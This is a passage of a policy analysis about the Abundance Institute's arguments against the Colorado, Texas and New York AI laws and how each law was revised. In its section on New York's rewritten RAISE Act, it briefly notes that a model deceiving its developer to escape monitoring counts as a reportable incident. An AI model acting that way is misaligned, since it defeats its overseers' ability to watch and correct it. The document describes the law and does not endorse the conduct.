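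Twenty-four people sent legislators the best-known letter against the Texas draft in December 2024, and Texas Policy Research posted it online. Nobody from the Abundance Institute signed it. The signatories included Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had written with Chilson before. Their arguments resemble the institute's but shouldn't be attributed to it.

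The letter's complaint that the draft would particularly hurt small businesses was mostly wrong, since the draft exempted them, though large customers might still have demanded paperwork from small vendors. The complaint about open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, was stronger. The draft protected an open-source developer only if the developer took reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system for high-risk decisions without substantially modifying it. That would be difficult with a general-purpose language model, which can rank résumés without modification.

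### Existing law and the question of intent

Chilson's objection to this type of law predates the institute. Writing in a personal capacity, Chilson and Thierer (2022) argued in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations* that such rules treat algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. They considered "fairness" too abstract to turn into rules developers could follow. They also argued that a regulator can't judge a machine learning system without its data, and that certifying each version would slow down software that changes weekly or even daily.

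The argument about certification doesn't apply well to Colorado. Its act didn't require government approval before a product went on sale, and its yearly assessments covered systems in use. The argument about abstraction is stronger, because an engineer can't learn much from the phrase "reasonable care" about how much inequality in the results is too much. But courts apply reasonable care in many other areas of law, and Colorado tied its definition to protected groups rather than to fairness in general.

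Chilson and Thierer instead proposed voluntary audits, ordinary lawsuits and existing discrimination laws. Thierer repeated the point about existing laws in discussing Texas, writing that discrimination was "already flatly illegal," according to R Street Institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in 'woke' Texas AI bill*. In November 2025, Barkley likewise advised Montana to pass a bill clarifying that discrimination law applies regardless of the technology.

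The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, has one of this kind. Its *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act* provides that conduct illegal for a human remains illegal when software carries it out. The act does not change existing burdens of proof or remedies, and it holds a technology's creator liable only for intentionally engaging in, directing or knowingly aiding discrimination.

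Neutrality makes sense because human managers discriminate too. Colorado's act would not require a yearly assessment from a company that ranked résumés by hand. Rules that apply only to software could push employers back toward human judgment that nobody tests.

The dispute is over unintentional discrimination. American law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means harming a protected group through a neutral practice. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that such a practice is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design is available. Victims don't have to prove what the creators intended.

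Software often discriminates without anyone intending it. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* describes D.K., a Deaf Indigenous job applicant in Colorado who was denied a fair chance by AI video software. According to the article, there is no reason to think the employer or the developer meant to discriminate. Under ALEC's model bill, D.K. could still bring any disparate impact claim against the employer that existing law allows, but the developer would be liable only if it had acted knowingly. The rule could reward developers for not testing for bias, because a company that never tests can more easily deny that it knew.

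Relying on existing law has two other weaknesses. Brookings argues that protection against disparate impact is patchy and that courts have weakened it, and clarifying that existing law covers AI would carry those gaps over. Rejected applicants also can't easily challenge software they don't know about. Colorado's notices would have told them about it, but the model bill requires none.

People had already proposed that Colorado rely on civil rights law instead of an AI act. In May 2024, Marshall (2024), of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, asked Polis to veto the act and strengthen the state's civil rights laws instead, which would go further than clarifying them. In August 2025, Senator Baisley proposed replacing the act with language nearly identical to ALEC's, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026* (2025). The bill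 had no House sponsor, and Plural Policy's *Tech-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act* (2025) page records no votes on it.

### What became of the bills

Virginia's legislature passed a similar measure, House Bill 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. He wrote in his veto message that the bill would stifle the AI industry and that many existing laws already protected consumers. Two days later, Czerniawski (2025), of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, quoted the message approvingly to Texas legislators.

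In Texas, Capriglione replaced the original TRAIGA with House Bill 149 on March 14, 2025, according to *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. The new law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove that intent, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). It also bans AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime. It drops the original bill's requirement that companies conduct impact assessments.

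The Texas law still lets the attorney general demand information about an AI system after a single consumer complaint, without first establishing reasonable suspicion. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) expected the state to review many companies and punish few. The industry group NetChoice opposed even this version, partly because it found the definition of intent unclear.

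Colorado took almost a year longer than Texas to revise its measure. In April 2025 legislators introduced a bill that would have tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections (SB25-318)* (2025), but it failed. A special session that August moved the original act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. In May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the original act before it took effect.

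The new law applies from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must write rules before then. It drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and reporting discrimination to the attorney general. It still requires notices, correction of wrong data and human review, though mostly for people who receive an adverse decision. The table shows what each law means for a Colorado or Texas company that uses software to rank applicants.

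| | Colorado AI Act | Texas House Bill 149 | Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Replaced before it took effect | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |
| Main duty on discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No intent to discriminate unlawfully | Existing discrimination law |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to applicants | Before use and after rejection | Not required of private employers | Before use and after rejection, with less detail at first |
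| Human review after rejection | If technically feasible | Not required | If commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix a violation | No fixed period | 60 days | 60 days, until 2030 |

Neither side got everything it wanted. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objected that the replacement bill removed important testing requirements and exempted many of the industries likely to use automated decisions. Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, complained that it had "no testing, no requirements" and that people would merely be told an automated decision had been made.

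The result was also mixed for the institute. Colorado now relies on existing discrimination law, as the institute's staff had recommended, but the new law lacks the protection for developers in ALEC's bill. A developer can be liable when a customer uses its system as intended and the output materially influences an unlawful decision, and Rice lists no requirement that the developer meant to discriminate. The law also removes the relief for small deployers, so even the smallest companies must send notices.

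### Who brought about the changes

Very little of this can be credited to the institute. The Colorado replacement came from a working group that Polis convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its members included consumer advocates and the chamber's president. Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that the bill was nearly identical to the group's draft, except for tighter limits on the time to fix violations. Rodriguez blamed technology companies' spending for the original act's defeat and said the new bill also reflected the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation.

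Chilson's most direct contribution was signing the August letter with 19 others. Within days, legislators delayed the act by five months, not the 18 the signatories wanted. Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes since 2024, and both had far more power to get them.

Koopman's article may have helped narrow the Texas bill, since it appeared seven weeks before Capriglione filed the narrower version. But President Trump had signed an order against burdensome AI rules the day before the article came out, and Davis Polk links the legislature's retreat to that order. The 24 signatories of the December letter had also been lobbying against the draft for weeks by then.

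## What did the institute say against New York's RAISE Act, and was it right?

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to keep the most capable AI models from causing or enabling disasters. Unlike the Colorado and Texas bills, it does not cover hiring, lending or other decisions about individuals, so an employer whose software unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would have no duties under it. Because the act regulates models and not their uses, it is a more direct test of Chilson's view that liability belongs with whoever misuses a model.

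### What the legislature passed in June 2025

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, applied to any company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also counted any model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The act exempted universities doing academic research.

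Before releasing a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety plan describing its safeguards, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous abilities, and naming the senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, review it every year, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

The plan was meant to prevent "critical harm," which the act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm counted only if the model helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

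A developer could not release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These included near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The act gave private plaintiffs no right to sue.

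### The letter Chilson signed

On May 12, 2025, Chilson and eight organizations sent legislative leaders a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Chilson was the only individual to sign. According to a footnote, Chilson's affiliation with the Abundance Institute was "for identification purposes only" and did not imply the institute's endorsement. Barkley's later list of policies to avoid includes the RAISE Act and California's similar SB 53 but gives no reasons.

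The signatories argued that reviews and audits before release would slow an industry that improves by rapid testing and shut out newcomers. They said no developer could foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and that liability for misuse was like "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road." They also called the bill premature and warned that it would make New York a national regulator. They wanted rules on specific misuses and enforcement of existing law instead, which is Chilson's usual position.

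The signatories' objections match the version Bores introduced in the New York State Assembly in March, but legislators changed several of the disputed provisions before the June vote. The March bill required a yearly independent audit. It also set fines of up to 5% of a developer's total computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which the signatories said penalized investment in research. The June text dropped the audits and capped the fines at fixed amounts. These caps were lower than the percentage-based fines only for developers that had spent more than $200 million, so the change mostly helped the largest companies.

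The signatories were wrong about two other details. They said fines would depend on a company's headcount, but the only fine of that kind was up to $10,000 for each employee the company retaliated against for raising a safety concern. The employee would have received the money. They also suggested that a developer might need "affirmative approval" before releasing a model, but neither version of the bill required it. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer judged badly.

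### Startups, misuse and vague duties

The letter cites more than 2,000 AI startups in New York as examples of what was at risk. The March bill would have covered almost none of them, because it already had the $100 million threshold, and a startup that builds on another company's model doesn't train a frontier model. Few companies of any size train one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that only three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI or OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, since developers often don't publish their training compute.

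Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named one possible exception, Safe Superintelligence, a startup without revenue that is thought to be doing large training runs. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, answered that a startup with a nine-figure computing budget can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it. Startups could still be harmed indirectly if developers delayed the models those startups build on, but the signatories didn't estimate the size of that harm.

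The complaint about misuse was stronger against the March version of the bill than the June version. The March version held a developer responsible for harm someone else caused if the developer had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely," and a capable general-purpose model makes many things easier. The June version could hold the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it. Even after a disaster, the state would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, for example by releasing the model without appropriate safeguards. The comparison with cars doesn't help the signatories much, because although carmakers aren't responsible for every accident, they do have to meet safety standards and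 recall dangerous cars.

Chilson prefers to punish the person who misuses a model, but there may be nobody to punish if the model acts with no meaningful human intervention.

The best objection to the June text was that its central duties were vague, though the letter says little about this. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made this objection in Lawfare. The act didn't specify how small the chance of 100 deaths had to be before a company could release a model. Its list of possible safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," which AI agents often do harmlessly, and a company would have had three days to decide whether such behavior was evidence of greater danger. Salib replied that every law has some vague terms, and that flexible ones are useful when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. That is a fair defense of "appropriate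 safeguards," since the phrase let companies choose their own safeguards. It is less persuasive for a ban on release, where a wrong guess could cost a company $10 million.

The ban would also have been hardest on open-source models. Their developers can't withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards, and the safety plan had to include tests of whether modification would increase the risk. Barkley says in the slides that AI policy should protect open source, so this may be part of the case against the act, but it isn't in the letter.

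The signatories also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university computing project, if models were so dangerous. The March text didn't name Empire AI, but it exempted academic research at universities, and a later version did name the project. Training a dangerous model at a university doesn't make it safer, so the objection is a reason to narrow the exemption, but not to reject the bill.

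### The case for acting before a disaster

Bores mainly argued that competition pushes AI companies to test less. If one company tests a model for six months and its rival tests for three, the rival launches first and takes customers, so the careful company cuts its testing next time. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores wrote that this was already happening and that companies had broken voluntary commitments. A legal minimum would let a company be careful without losing customers to a rival that isn't.

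Bores answered the charge that regulation drives companies away by noting that New York had imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017 and on other businesses in 2019, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." This shows that an industry can survive such rules, but not that complying with them costs little. An AI developer also couldn't have escaped the RAISE Act by moving, because the act applied to any frontier model operating in New York.

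Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of most AI regulation, asked why writers who accept that AI could kill thousands of people keep opposing the bills aimed at that danger. Salib was answering Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who wanted Congress to act instead. Salib argued that their objections about vague terms, weak enforcement and burdens on small firms would apply to almost any law, and that the RAISE Act did better on them than most. Salib also thought Congress was unlikely to pass anything better soon. In Salib's view, a single state law could not create a patchwork, other states could copy it, and Congress could still preempt state laws if they became a problem.

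This is a good answer to people who share Salib's view of the danger, but it is less clear that Chilson does. The letter describes the bill's benefits as "speculative" and refers to "unpredictable or theoretical harms," so its signatories aren't inconsistent in the way Salib describes. They disagree with him about how likely a catastrophe is, or at least about how much evidence lawmakers need before acting. Waiting for proof is sensible for most products because legislators can fix the law after the first injuries, but it is a poor rule when the first incident could kill a hundred people.

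### What Governor Hochul signed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators would rewrite it. The rewrite became law on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It repealed the June text and replaced it with one modeled on California's SB 53 (New York State Senate, 2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer found in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (2026) that it copies California's wording in many places. Hochul didn't explain the change publicly, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think the California approach probably seemed less exposed to attacks from industry, which had lobbied hard. Transformer found that one group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000.

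| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as rewritten | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
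| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New whistleblower protections | No | No | Yes |

The rewrite met several of the critics' objections. A large developer must still publish a safety framework and follow it, but the state no longer requires the safeguards to be "appropriate." Most reportable incidents now involve actual death, injury or major damage, although a model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. The maximum fines, which apply only to large developers, fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers, probably including Safe Superintelligence, have lighter duties.

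These changes also weaken Bores's argument about the race. A company losing to a faster rival can now shorten its tests by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publicity may discourage that, but the law no longer sets a minimum for the tests.

### Do the states impose conflicting duties?

New York's act turned out to be compatible with California's law, although the signatories had warned that it could conflict with other states' laws. A company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's, and it can use largely the same safety framework in both states. Companies still face some duplicate paperwork. New York requires large developers to register, disclose their main owners and help pay for the office that oversees them, which is unlikely to trouble a company with $500 million in revenue.

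Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires the independent audits that New York dropped and California leaves optional. It starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A developer can obey all three laws by hiring an auditor, so the laws still don't conflict. But many of the companies covered by New York's law will have to undergo the audits that Chilson and the other signatories opposed there.

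That fits Chilson's later argument, that the strictest state can set the national rule, much better than it fits the patchwork argument. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) also described New York and California as effectively setting safety rules for the country. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but that includes almost any model available online. The signatories were right about this, although the same is true of most state laws on products sold nationwide.

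The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet measure its costs or the harm it prevents. Registration opened on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which could make New York's rules differ from California's again. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul had also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch." California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 doesn't include one.
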